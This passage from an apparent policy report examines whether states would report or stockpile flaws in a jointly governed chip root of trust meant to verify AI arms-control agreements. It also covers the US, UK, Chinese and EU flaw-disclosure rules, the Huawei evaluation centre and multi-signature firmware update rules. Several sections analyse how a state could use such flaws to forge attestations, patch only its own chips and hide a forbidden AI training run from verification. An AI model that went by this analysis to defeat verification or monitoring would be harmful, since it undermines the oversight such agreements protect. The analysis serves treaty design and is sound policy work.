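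With the damage doubled and a 20% chance that B already has the flaw, A should report immediately whatever the rate of rediscovery. Proposals for reducing stockpiles tend to rely on this kind of reasoning. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that states are more likely to consider reporting a flaw if more than one of them has it, because its effect is then uncertain and everyone gains from a patch. This seems right for most flaws, but the last row of the table is an exception. If V is at least D, A would keep the flaw even after learning that B has it.

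D may also be smaller than it first appears. Many attacks on existing roots of trust, including Fabricked and BadFuse, require the attacker to be the machine's operator. B could not use such a flaw against chips in A's data centres unless it had taken control of them by some other means. A's own machines would then face little risk, and the main harm to A if B learned of the flaw would be that B could cheat too.

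A would also find it hard to tell whether B was using the flaw. The NSA could watch the internet for signs of its stolen tools. But if B used a flaw to hide a forbidden training run, it would do so inside its own buildings, where A has no sensors and relies on the chips' attestations instead. Years without any sign that B had the flaw would therefore be very weak evidence that it didn't.

### Repairing one's own chips in secret

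The argument that sharing discourages hoarding holds only if A is exposed to the flaw it keeps secret. If A could fix its own chips without fixing anyone else's, D would shrink but V would not. In the starting example, a private repair that removed 70% of the damage would reduce D to V, leaving A with no reason ever to report the flaw.

Governments can sometimes get protection that other customers lack. Most modern Intel computers contain the Management Engine, a small processor with its own firmware and extensive access to the rest of the machine. Intel gave ordinary owners no official way to turn it off. In 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disables most of it early in startup. The setting's name referred to the "High Assurance Platform", a US government programme for secure computers. Intel confirmed that it had added the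 setting at the request of computer makers whose customer was evaluating the programme.

The switch shows that a state with influence over a supplier can reduce its own exposure to a component while everyone else goes on using it. Intel put the switch in chips it sold to all its customers, and for some time outsiders didn't know it was there. No public evidence shows that the US government asked for it because it was keeping a particular flaw secret, and the request could be explained by a desire to run as little unnecessary code as possible.

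Identical firmware and attestation would make this harder with a jointly governed device. A could not install a repaired version 7 in the usual way, because the new code would need the other blocs' signatures. Even if A got the code onto its chips, the chips would measure it during boot and report a different version. Attestation would also reveal a hidden switch, as long as the chip measured its own settings.

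Unfortunately, the most serious flaws would also let A get around these obstacles and repair only its own machines. If the flaw is in the signature check, A can use it to install repaired firmware without anyone's approval. If the flaw exposes the secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys, as BadFuse does, A can keep attesting that its chips run the ordinary version 7. Inspectors might notice the change if they removed a chip and examined its memory, but they would have to be looking for it.

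A also has simpler ways to protect itself. Because it knows where the flaw is, it could restrict who operates its machines or filter the network traffic that an attack would need. A filter at the edge of the data centre would not appear in the chips' attestations. If A protected only some machines, or used measures that other blocs had no reason to copy, other governments might wonder why. A general tightening of security would reveal much less.

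### What undetected cheating is worth

For an ordinary flaw, V is mostly the value of the intelligence A gathers with it. A flaw in the shared chip could also give A a more powerful AI model than the agreement allows any other bloc to have. Governments that thought such a lead could decide a conflict might think it outweighs almost any damage B could do with the same flaw. They would be in the last row of the table, where speeding up rediscovery makes no difference.

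The value of cheating is also unlikely to arrive evenly over time, although the model assumes it does, because one long training run might be enough. Suppose A needs four months to train the forbidden AI model. A rediscovery rate of 50% a year looks reassuring in the table because it cuts the time to report to five months, but that still leaves A time to finish. A could then report the flaw, help write a patch that makes the chip safer for B and C, and get credit for being open, while keeping the AI model.

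How soon a state reports a flaw is therefore a poor measure of how honestly it has behaved. B and C would need to find out what A did before the report, but the obvious records to check are attestations from the affected chips, which A could have falsified by exploiting the flaw.

Cheating carries risks that the model leaves out. A secret training run needs electricity, staff and a large number of chips, any of which might attract attention. Other governments could respond severely if they found out. A flaw in the chip is also worth less to A when an agreement has several independent means of verification, because A would have to defeat the others too. V is highest when governments rely on the root of trust for all verification.

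### When both sides are making the same choice

So far A has treated B's behaviour as a fixed probability, but B faces the same decision. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this decision as a game between two states that use the same software.

State 1 finds each flaw first with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p, so p measures state 1's skill relative to its rival's. The finder can report the flaw or stockpile it. If it reports the flaw, the maker fixes it at once and both states get a payoff of 0. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and must then make the same choice. Neither state knows whether it found the flaw first.

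While a flaw remains open, criminals and others do damage δ in each country, where δ is between 0 and 1. If only one state holds the flaw, its payoff is 1 − δ and its rival's is −1 − δ. If both hold it, their advantages cancel out and each gets −δ.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Moore and colleagues found none in which both states report, except in the extreme case where δ equals 1. If state 1 knows that its rival always reports, it can infer that it is the first to find any open flaw it comes across, since otherwise the maker would already have fixed it. State 1 can then stockpile the flaw at little risk, because the worst that can happen is that the rival also finds it and has it fixed.

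When the two states are equally skilled, both stockpile if δ is below one third. Above one third, one stockpiles and the other reports. If their skills differ enough, the less skilled state is the one that reports, because it has less chance of gaining an advantage and still suffers the social damage.

They then let the rate of rediscovery, r, vary separately from skill. For equally skilled states, their payoffs imply that both will stockpile when δ is at most (1 − r)/(1 + r). At r = 0.1, which they considered the best estimate for Windows, both stockpile unless δ is above about 0.82. At r = 0.5 the limit falls to 0.33, and at r = 0.9 to about 0.05. For rival services studying the same small body of code, r would probably be towards the upper end of this range. That would be enough to keep the states from both stockpiling, but one of them still would unless r or δ were exactly 1.

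In their second game, a state that keeps a flaw secret uses it to attack, and if both states have the flaw, the faster one wins. Again, there is no equilibrium in which both report. A state that is readier to attack than its rival always attacks, however far behind it is technically. This matters for a treaty because a government that keeps its promises is, in effect, the slower one. Moore and colleagues likewise argue that if the United States respected a ban on cyberattacks and Russia did not, there could be an equilibrium in which the US reports flaws and Russia attacks with them.

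These games are simple, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. There are only two states, attacks always succeed, and nobody retaliates. Moore and colleagues thought that a third state might change the results, and here there are three blocs, A, B and C. The games also assume that a state cannot both repair its own systems and keep the flaw for use against others, but some flaws in a root of trust would allow both. Finally, they assume that a report leads to an immediate fix. With a jointly governed device, A would have to describe an unpatched flaw to its rivals and then wait for them to agree on a fix. These last two differences make reporting less attractive than it is in the games.

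Governments report many of the flaws they find. According to Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, said the US government reported 91% of the flaws it found. This suggests that states don't keep every flaw they can, but the remaining 9% could contain most of the value. A flaw that would let a state break an arms control agreement would be a strong candidate for withholding.

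In *Wannacry About the Tragedy of the Commons?*, Schulze and Reinhold (2018) use the case of EternalBlue to describe the withholding of flaws as a commons problem. Every state would gain from finding and closing flaws, because attacks on common software harm them all. But each also wants to keep some flaws secret for spying, policing or war, and the more states do this, the less safe everyone becomes. Schulze and Reinhold compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

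The same thing happens in the model once there is a third bloc. If B has the flaw, it can do as much damage to C as to A, but A has no reason to take C's losses into account. If it did, D would double and A would report after 1.9 years instead of 5.2. If A also counted the harm its own use of the flaw did to B and C, it would probably report at once. Schulze and Reinhold see international disclosure rules as the solution and ask what minimum set of rules states could agree on. Such rules would have to cover flaws known to only one government, and that government would have to disclose them itself.

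## How governments decide, and what happens when the maker includes a rival

Some governments have a procedure, called an equities process, for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. Each agency argues for its own interests, or equities. One may want to keep a way into a foreign network, while another wants to protect the hospitals and banks that run the same software. The United States Government (2017) published the charter of the best-documented example, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, seven months after the leak of EternalBlue. The process suits a product such as Windows, whose maker is a company that wants to fix the flaw, but the maker of a jointly governed root of trust would include the governments that US agencies most want to spy on.

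### The US process, step by step

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that holds it sends a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the decision has five business days to say so and to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If agencies disagree, they hold talks within seven business days.

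If the talks fail, the Equities Review Board decides. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, State, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board seeks consensus and takes a majority vote if it can't reach one. An agency that loses can appeal within the White House's National Security Council system, and disclosure waits until the appeal is over.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the board withholds the flaw, it must review the flaw again every year until somebody discloses it, it becomes public, or a fix makes it harmless.

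The board can also choose something between release and secrecy. It can give selected organisations a workaround without explaining the flaw, inform US and allied governments at a classified level, limit how US agencies use the flaw, or tell the vendor indirectly.

### Bloc A's flaw before the board

Suppose bloc A is the United States and NSA engineers have found the flaw in version 7. If every step takes the full time allowed, 13 business days pass before the board sees the case. Release could take another seven business days after the decision. The total is four working weeks, plus the time the board and any appeal take.

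Annex B of the charter lists the considerations the board must weigh. The right-hand column below shows how they might apply to the flaw in version 7. This is inference, because the charter was written before anyone proposed such a device.

| Factors in Annex B | What the board considers | Likely effect for the flaw in version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and harm | How widely people use the product, how much they rely on its security, how badly an attacker could hurt them | Favours release: the chip is in every AI data centre in A |
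| Discovery by others | How likely adversaries are to find the flaw and use it, and what access they would need | Favours release, unless only the machine's operator can use the flaw |
| Repair | How likely the vendor is to produce an effective patch, how soon owners would install it, whether attackers could learn the flaw from it | Favours secrecy if B might refuse to sign |
| Operational value | What the flaw is worth to spies, soldiers and police, and whether they have another way to get the same result | Favours secrecy, perhaps strongly |
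| Commercial relations | What would happen to relations with industry if the government's knowledge came out | Favours release if US companies sell the chips |
| International relations | What would happen to relations with other countries if it came out | Favours release early on, but may favour secrecy later |

The shared device differs most from Windows on the repair factor. When the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, Microsoft can write and sign a patch without asking anyone. If the NSA told the vendor of a jointly governed device, engineers who work for B would receive a precise description of an unpatched flaw in America's AI data centres, and A could not patch it without B's signature. An NSA official could argue, in the charter's own terms, that disclosure would arm an adversary without producing a patch. The argument is stronger for a flaw in the ROM, because nobody can patch it.

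The international factor may also favor reporting a flaw at first and withholding it later. A government that reports a flaw after a week looks cooperative, but one that reports it after three years invites B and C to ask what it did in the meantime. Reporting a withheld flaw therefore becomes more embarrassing each year, even though the yearly review is supposed to make it easier.

If the board is divided, a compromise could be worse for the agreement than simply withholding the flaw. Agencies that wanted to protect US data centres could accept a classified warning and a workaround for American operators, while the NSA kept the flaw. A would then have secretly protected its own side and would have little reason ever to report the flaw.

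### What the charter's wording favours

Several provisions of the charter favour release. It prioritises the public's interest in cybersecurity and says the government should disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using it. It also says that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Because decisions to withhold are reviewed every year, only a decision to release is final.

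The charter's main provisions favouring secrecy concern flaws that the board may never decide on. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the United States discloses, and a classified annex contains further exemptions. B therefore could not tell from the public text whether a flaw in an arms control device would reach the board. C's intelligence service could also find a flaw in the shared chip and pass it to A on condition that A told nobody, though no public evidence shows this.

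Under a separate rule for cryptography, an agency that finds a flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the process. The rule does not itself permit secrecy, but it lets the agency with the most use for the flaw describe it and recommend whether to disclose it. The rule would probably cover much of a jointly governed root of trust, since the US government is unlikely to accept such a device unless the NSA has approved its cryptography.

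### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years the only public measure of the process was a percentage, such as the 91% that Michael Rogers gave when he was director of the NSA. The first count came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number since patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

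The count leaves out how many flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot calculate a disclosure rate from it. It does make the 91% less reassuring. If that rate applied to new submissions in 2023, the board would have disclosed 29 of about 32 flaws and withheld about three. Yet it also released ten older flaws that year, more than three years' worth at that pace. Either earlier boards withheld considerably more than three flaws a year, or the board released unusually many older flaws in 2023.

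Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds some useful context. A decision to withhold stands until the next yearly review, unless the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The public does not know which of these led the board to change its mind about the ten. If other parties had found them, the number would help to measure rediscovery. Katie Moussouris, a former adviser to a US government cyber safety board, also doubts that the board can judge risk well, since even Microsoft struggles to work out how many other companies have built its code into their products. (This might be easier for a shared root of trust, because an agreement would probably require a register of chips.)

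Congress requires a public appendix for every year from 2018 on, but the 2023 appendix was the only one available when Zero Day reported on its figures in early 2025. No later count seems to have appeared.

Only the reporting duty is law, and the rest is policy that a president can change as long as the congressional intelligence committees hear about it. Between 2010 and 2013, most agencies ignored an earlier version of the process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally. A rival government could not safely base a treaty on such a procedure, even if it liked the wording.

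### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's process is broadly similar, but its intelligence agencies run it. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, published an outline in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the agencies considers each flaw and refers the cases it cannot settle to a more senior board. The panel includes staff of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, and the NCSC's chief executive oversees the process. The experts start by presuming that a flaw should be disclosed, then weigh how necessary it is for operations, how dangerous it is to leave open, and whether anyone could fix it. They review withheld flaws at least once a year.

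GCHQ's exemptions matter for long-lived hardware. Its review process does not cover flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, or flaws that an allied agency has already considered and shared. If A's board withheld the flaw in version 7 and A told Britain about it, Britain would not have to conduct its own review.

China's 2021 rules cover flaws that a product's maker finds or hears about. A maker in China must report the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The ministry's platform then passes the report to a notification centre under the police ministry and to the national computer emergency team. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a logging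 tool, to the American foundation that maintained the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses these reports. Microsoft reported in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that hackers based in China had used more zero-days in the rules' first full year, and judged the rules a likely reason. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the reports could reach spies through the national emergency team, whose partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

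This is stronger evidence that Chinese intelligence could exploit reported flaws than that it has done so. The rules do not mention the Ministry of State Security, and faster patching is a good reason for a government to want early reports. Chinese hackers might have used more zero-days simply because China trained more people to find them. Beijing routinely denies hacking other countries, and no published case seems to trace a flaw from a company's compulsory report to an intelligence operation. Still, vendors have begun to act on the suspicion. In 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time Microsoft was preparing the patches, the company stopped sending sample attack code in advance to security firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state.

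The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires the maker to report flaws, but only those that attackers are exploiting. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, the reporting duties and their deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the team normally shares them with its counterparts in other member states. While the law was in draft, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that European governments might use such reports for spying too.

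The Act would not cover the kind of cheating that matters most for a treaty. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. If A uses the flaw in its own data centre to hide a forbidden training run, the owner has given permission, so the maker could know about it and still not have to report it under the 24-hour rule.

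### One flaw under all four sets of rules

| Rules | Flaws covered | Time limit | Who learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equities process | Those US agencies obtain, with exemptions | Seven business days from a decision to release, where possible | Other US agencies, then the vendor |
| UK equities process | Those British intelligence agencies obtain, with exemptions | Yearly review of withheld flaws | Intelligence agencies, then the vendor |
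| China's 2021 rules | Any that a maker in China finds or hears of | 48 hours | Industry ministry, police ministry's centre, national emergency team |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Any that the maker knows attackers are exploiting | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | National emergency teams, EU cybersecurity agency |

Now let B be China and C a European bloc that includes Britain. The US board votes for release, and the NSA describes the flaw to the joint maker on a Monday. The maker has engineers and a legal entity in China, and that entity must report the flaw to the Chinese ministry by Wednesday. European authorities hear about the flaw only if someone is already using it to attack other people's machines, in which case they get a first warning by Tuesday. Britain's process does not apply because no British agency found the flaw.

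Even if the joint maker fixed a flaw in 83 days, as AMD did with its microcode flaw, the Chinese government would have the details for about 81 days before a patch existed. The US board would know this when it voted. China's rules therefore weaken the case in Washington for disclosing a flaw, even if Chinese intelligence never looks at the reports.

If a Chinese company finds the flaw first, it must tell the ministry within 48 hours and may tell the joint maker. It may not warn the US government directly, so the US would depend on the maker to pass the report on. If a Chinese intelligence agency finds the flaw, none of the four sets of rules obliges it to tell anyone, and China has published no equities process. The EU Act likewise puts no duty on the intelligence services of member states.

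A treaty could override some of this, for instance by requiring that every member receive the same report at the same time. Without such a clause, the joint maker's lawyers might advise its Chinese and American staff to follow incompatible instructions.

### Britain's experience with Huawei

Britain has spent years looking for flaws in a rival's equipment and reporting them to the company that made it. When British telephone networks began to rely on Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, the government and the company agreed to set up an evaluation centre, which opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and studied the company's source code. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official reported each year on the centre's work.

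The staff found many defects. In its 2019 report the board described one Huawei product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, so a flaw fixed in one copy could survive in another. The board could offer only limited assurance that the risks to national security were manageable. The NCSC did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. They looked like the result of bad engineering, but any attacker could exploit them. In its 2020 report the board disclosed that the staff had found a flaw of national significance, and that network operators had taken extraordinary measures to contain it. The board had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

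The centre's staff also had a more basic task, confirming that the source code they read would produce the software running in British networks. For years, Huawei's method of building software made this very difficult. A jointly governed root of trust would need the same check for every firmware version, or B could read clean code for version 8 and then sign firmware built from different code.

The arrangement suggests that rivals can report flaws to each other, at least when a company wants to keep its customers. Huawei had sales to lose and could sign its own patches. It promised $2 billion for better engineering, though the results did not convince the board. No one had announced finding a backdoor when the British government banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in 2020. The government acted because American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and Britain could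 no longer be confident in their replacements.

An American example shows more clearly how useful a flaw in such equipment can be to a spy. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters, partly to learn how to exploit equipment that many of the agency's targets used. GCHQ had similar interests abroad while its officials oversaw a centre that was helping Huawei to fix security flaws. No public evidence shows that GCHQ held back anything the centre found, but an agency that both spies and inspects equipment will always have this conflict of interest.

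### More flaws than a committee can consider

AI has increased the number of flaws that such procedures may have to handle. *Policy Pulse* reports that Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by July 2026. Some of the volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) describes a similar increase at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, from a few flaws a year to several a week.

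In September 2026, Daniel and the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey called for replacing the US process, or at least changing it substantially. They argue in *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) that AI will soon find so many flaws that the government must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel's view carries weight because he was once responsible for making the process work.

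The board disclosed 39 flaws in a year. If agencies brought it 6,202 and it withheld 9% of them, it would have about 560 to review again every year, on top of the new ones. Ten departments could not seriously discuss each of these, so they would need a general rule, and the choice of rule would matter more than any single vote. Healey warned in Zero Day's report on the 2023 figures that the Trump administration might withhold flaws by default and disclose them only when there was a reason to.

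The flood also makes a slow patch more dangerous. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. In the shared device, B and C would have to examine version 8 before signing it, so the proposed repair would reveal the flaw to them even if A had described it only vaguely.

The US government's main practical response so far is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is part of the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It began work in July 2026. Companies and open-source groups can use it voluntarily to avoid scanning the same code twice, confirm that a reported flaw is real and decide which patches should go out first.

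Critics have mostly doubted that Gold Eagle can do what the government promised. Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the promises were overblown, although the programme might help organisations choose what to patch first. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that persuading companies to take part could be one of its biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

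Gold Eagle's membership would worry a foreign government more. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the six officials who make up the clearinghouse under the president's executive order, including the director of the NSA. If an American company found a flaw in the shared chip and reported it to Gold Eagle, B would probably assume that the NSA had it too. A suspects the same of reports to China's ministry. Reporting is voluntary under the American scheme and compulsory under the Chinese one, which matters to the companies, but B still could not tell which flaws the NSA had seen.

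### The NSA and AI research on cryptography

In December 2026 a dispute began over flaws that nobody had found yet. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

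In addition to seeking advance notice, the government had reportedly asked companies to pause research on AI-powered cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this research at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied.

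The NSA was considering further restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The charter already requires an agency that finds a flaw in NSA-approved cryptography to take it to the NSA. The first-look proposal would extend much the same requirement to private companies, though Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

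The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' results and use them to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. A pause also goes further than hoarding, because it prevents discovery as well as disclosure. If the work would otherwise have leaked, a pause makes everyone safer for now.

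The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which gives him some support. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA's position would be more persuasive if the pause were short and defenders used it to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

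Roots of trust can't quickly replace cryptography built into their circuits, and anyone who broke it could forge both firmware and attestations. If an American company working on the shared chip found such a weakness, the NSA might see it before the joint maker did. Reuters' other source warned that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. At a joint maker, those cryptographers could include the engineers in B and C who would have to review the patch.

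## How signing by several parties creates a veto

After engineers in B and C have reviewed a patch, their governments must sign it, and every chip must check the signatures before installing it. The chip's rule for accepting signatures determines how many governments it takes to install a bad update and how many it takes to block a good one.

### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short algorithm. The chip receives the new firmware with a list of signatures, each labelled with the signer it came from. It already holds the public keys of all n signers and the number k, which is how many of them have to approve. It then works as follows:

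1. Hash the firmware.
2. Take the next signature on the list. Skip it if the label matches no authorised signer, or if that signer already counts towards the total.
3. Check the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the total.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as the total reaches k. Reject it if the list runs out first.

The chip skips repeated signatures, so one government can't approve an update alone by sending its signature k times. But the chip identifies signers only by their keys, so a government that secretly controlled two keys would count as two signers.

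The algorithm doesn't check version numbers, so the chip needs a separate rollback check before it installs anything. The governments' signatures have to cover the version number, or an attacker could relabel version 6 as version 9.

The algorithm does not record refusals. If a signature is missing, the chip rejects the firmware, but anyone can resubmit it later with the missing signature added. Signers also cannot withdraw a signature. If B and C sign version 8 in March and find a mistake in it in April, A can still add its signature in May and install version 8, unless the signed firmware carries an expiry date or the chip already has a newer version.

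### Separate signatures and threshold signatures

Petrie and Aarne's algorithm uses a separate signature from each government. The governments could instead produce a single threshold signature by splitting one private key into n shares, so that any k of the holders could sign together without assembling the whole key. The chip would store one public key and check one signature, as chips with a single manufacturer do now. The governments could also issue new shares to a different set of signers without changing the chip, but they would have to trust the previous holders to destroy their old shares.

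With separate signatures, anyone who has the update can see which governments have signed it and which have not. A threshold signature usually looks the same whichever k governments made it, and if too few take part, there is no signature. Those who took part in a failed attempt might know who stayed away, but they would have no signature to show anyone else.

For a treaty, separate signatures are probably better, because a government that blocks a patch then has to do so openly. A missing signature is still only weak evidence that a government blocked the patch, since under a 4-of-5 rule the fifth government may just have been slower than the others. Petrie and Aarne also point out that a signature proves that someone signed, but proving that someone did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

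The last government to sign could exploit this by keeping its signature secret. Suppose B and C sign version 8, publish their signatures and wait for A. A announces that it needs more time, but signs in private. It now has the only complete set of signatures and can patch its own chips while B's and C's remain vulnerable. B and C would find out when they next inspected A's chips, which would attest to version 8, unless A had patched only chips that it kept out of the inspections. The governments could prevent this by sending their signatures to a common office that released only complete sets, if they could agree on who should run the office.

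### How many signers it takes to approve or block

A malicious update, such as one with a hidden backdoor, needs k signatures. The attacker could get them by colluding, stealing keys, or hiding the backdoor well enough to fool the other governments' reviewers.

If b of the n signers refuse, n − b are still willing to sign, and the update fails if that is fewer than the k required. So b must be greater than n − k, and the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 signers. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule, their formula gives 1, but a single refusal leaves four willing signers, which is enough to approve the update. Under a 5-of-5 rule, it gives 0, which would mean that an update could fail even if nobody refused.

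The number of signers needed to approve an update and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of signers. With five signers the sum is six, so requiring one more signature makes a malicious update harder to approve but also reduces by one the number of signers needed to block a good update. Adding signers raises the sum. Under a 5-of-9 rule, approving and blocking each take five signers, but rival states might struggle to find nine signers who were independent of one another.

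Suppose attackers are already using a flaw, and each of five signers has a 90% chance of signing the patch in time, independently of the others. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the patch passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A 4-of-5 rule also allows the five cases in which exactly one signer fails, which add 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.33 and bring the total to 0.92. A 3-of-5 rule allows ten more cases, in which two signers fail, which add 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.07 and bring the total to 0.99. To match that under a 5-of-5 rule, each signer would need a 99.8% chance of signing in time.

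On these assumptions, 3-of-5 also protects well against malicious updates. If each signer independently had a 10% chance of approving one, it would pass 0.9% of the time under 3-of-5, 0.05% under 4-of-5 and 0.001% under 5-of-5.

Governments do not decide independently, though. If two of the five are close allies who always act together, there are four decisions instead of five, and one of them determines two signatures.

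| Rule | Signers needed to approve | Signers needed to block | Chance that the patch passes, all independent | Chance that the patch passes, two allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The alliance makes the patch more likely to pass under 5-of-5, because one fewer government might separately fail to sign, but less likely under 4-of-5, because the two allies can now block it by themselves. Under 3-of-5, the allies need only one partner to pass a malicious update, and the chance of one passing triples to 2.8%. If three of the five governments were allied, they could approve any update under 3-of-5 without the other two.

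A crisis could link the signers' decisions even more closely than an alliance. If A and B were near war, each might refuse to sign anything the other had written, just when they were most likely to attack each other's computers. A signer that was 90% reliable on average might be far less reliable in the few months when a patch mattered most.

The rule also affects how long a successful patch takes. If the five governments need 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 days to review it, the patch is ready after 15 days under 3-of-5, 30 days under 4-of-5 and 90 days under 5-of-5.

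### Why each major state would want a veto

On these figures, 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 looks best, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to hold out for something closer to 5-of-5. The reasons have more to do with rules than with patches, because in the version of the device that enforces an agreement, the firmware determines what the chips may do. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that the rules will be neutral. A coalition with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology.

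An update can also change who approves later updates and how many signatures those updates need. Under a plain 4-of-5 rule, no government has a veto, so any four could use one update to remove the fifth from the list of approvers.

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states different numbers of votes, and perhaps giving some to large multinational companies. This could create vetoes without calling them that. Suppose an update needs eight of ten votes, so three votes can block it. If A, B and C have three votes each and the smaller states share the last one, each of the three large blocs can stop any update alone, though the rule looks like a supermajority, and the smaller states cannot. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states could act together as one of the required signers, which would give them a real say but would also add another party able to block a patch.

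There is a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state. Aarne and Petrie note that some might welcome it as a check on concentrated power, and that states might accept it if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. The second argument seems unlikely to persuade a country that leads in AI, which would have a good idea of who the others wanted to restrain.

If every major state has a veto, new restrictions need the consent of the state least worried about the danger. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant signer dominates the system. Suppose five states would accept a restriction once they believed the risk of a catastrophe exceeded 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% respectively. If all five must sign, nothing happens until the last state believes the risk exceeds 30%. If four signatures are enough, the threshold is 10%, and if three are enough, it is 5%. Adding signers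 to a system that requires unanimity can raise the threshold but never lower it.

This conclusion depends on the rules starting out loose. If they start out strict and the signers are deciding whether to relax them, the most cautious state can block the change. Requiring unanimity keeps the current firmware in place unless every signer agrees to replace it, so blocking a patch leaves the flaw on the chips.

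A state that insists on a veto over rules will probably want one over patches too. It might let fewer signers approve bug fixes if a chip could distinguish them from rule changes, but no chip can. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to change a parameter within a specified range, which is workable because firmware can check whether a number is in range. But most patches consist of new code, and no similar check could establish that new code only fixes a flaw and does not also tighten a rule or open a backdoor.

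### The Update Framework and freeze attacks

Ordinary software projects also need protection from stolen keys and blocked updates. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates, grew out of research that found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux. It divides the work of signing among four main roles:

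| Role | What the role signs |
|---|---|
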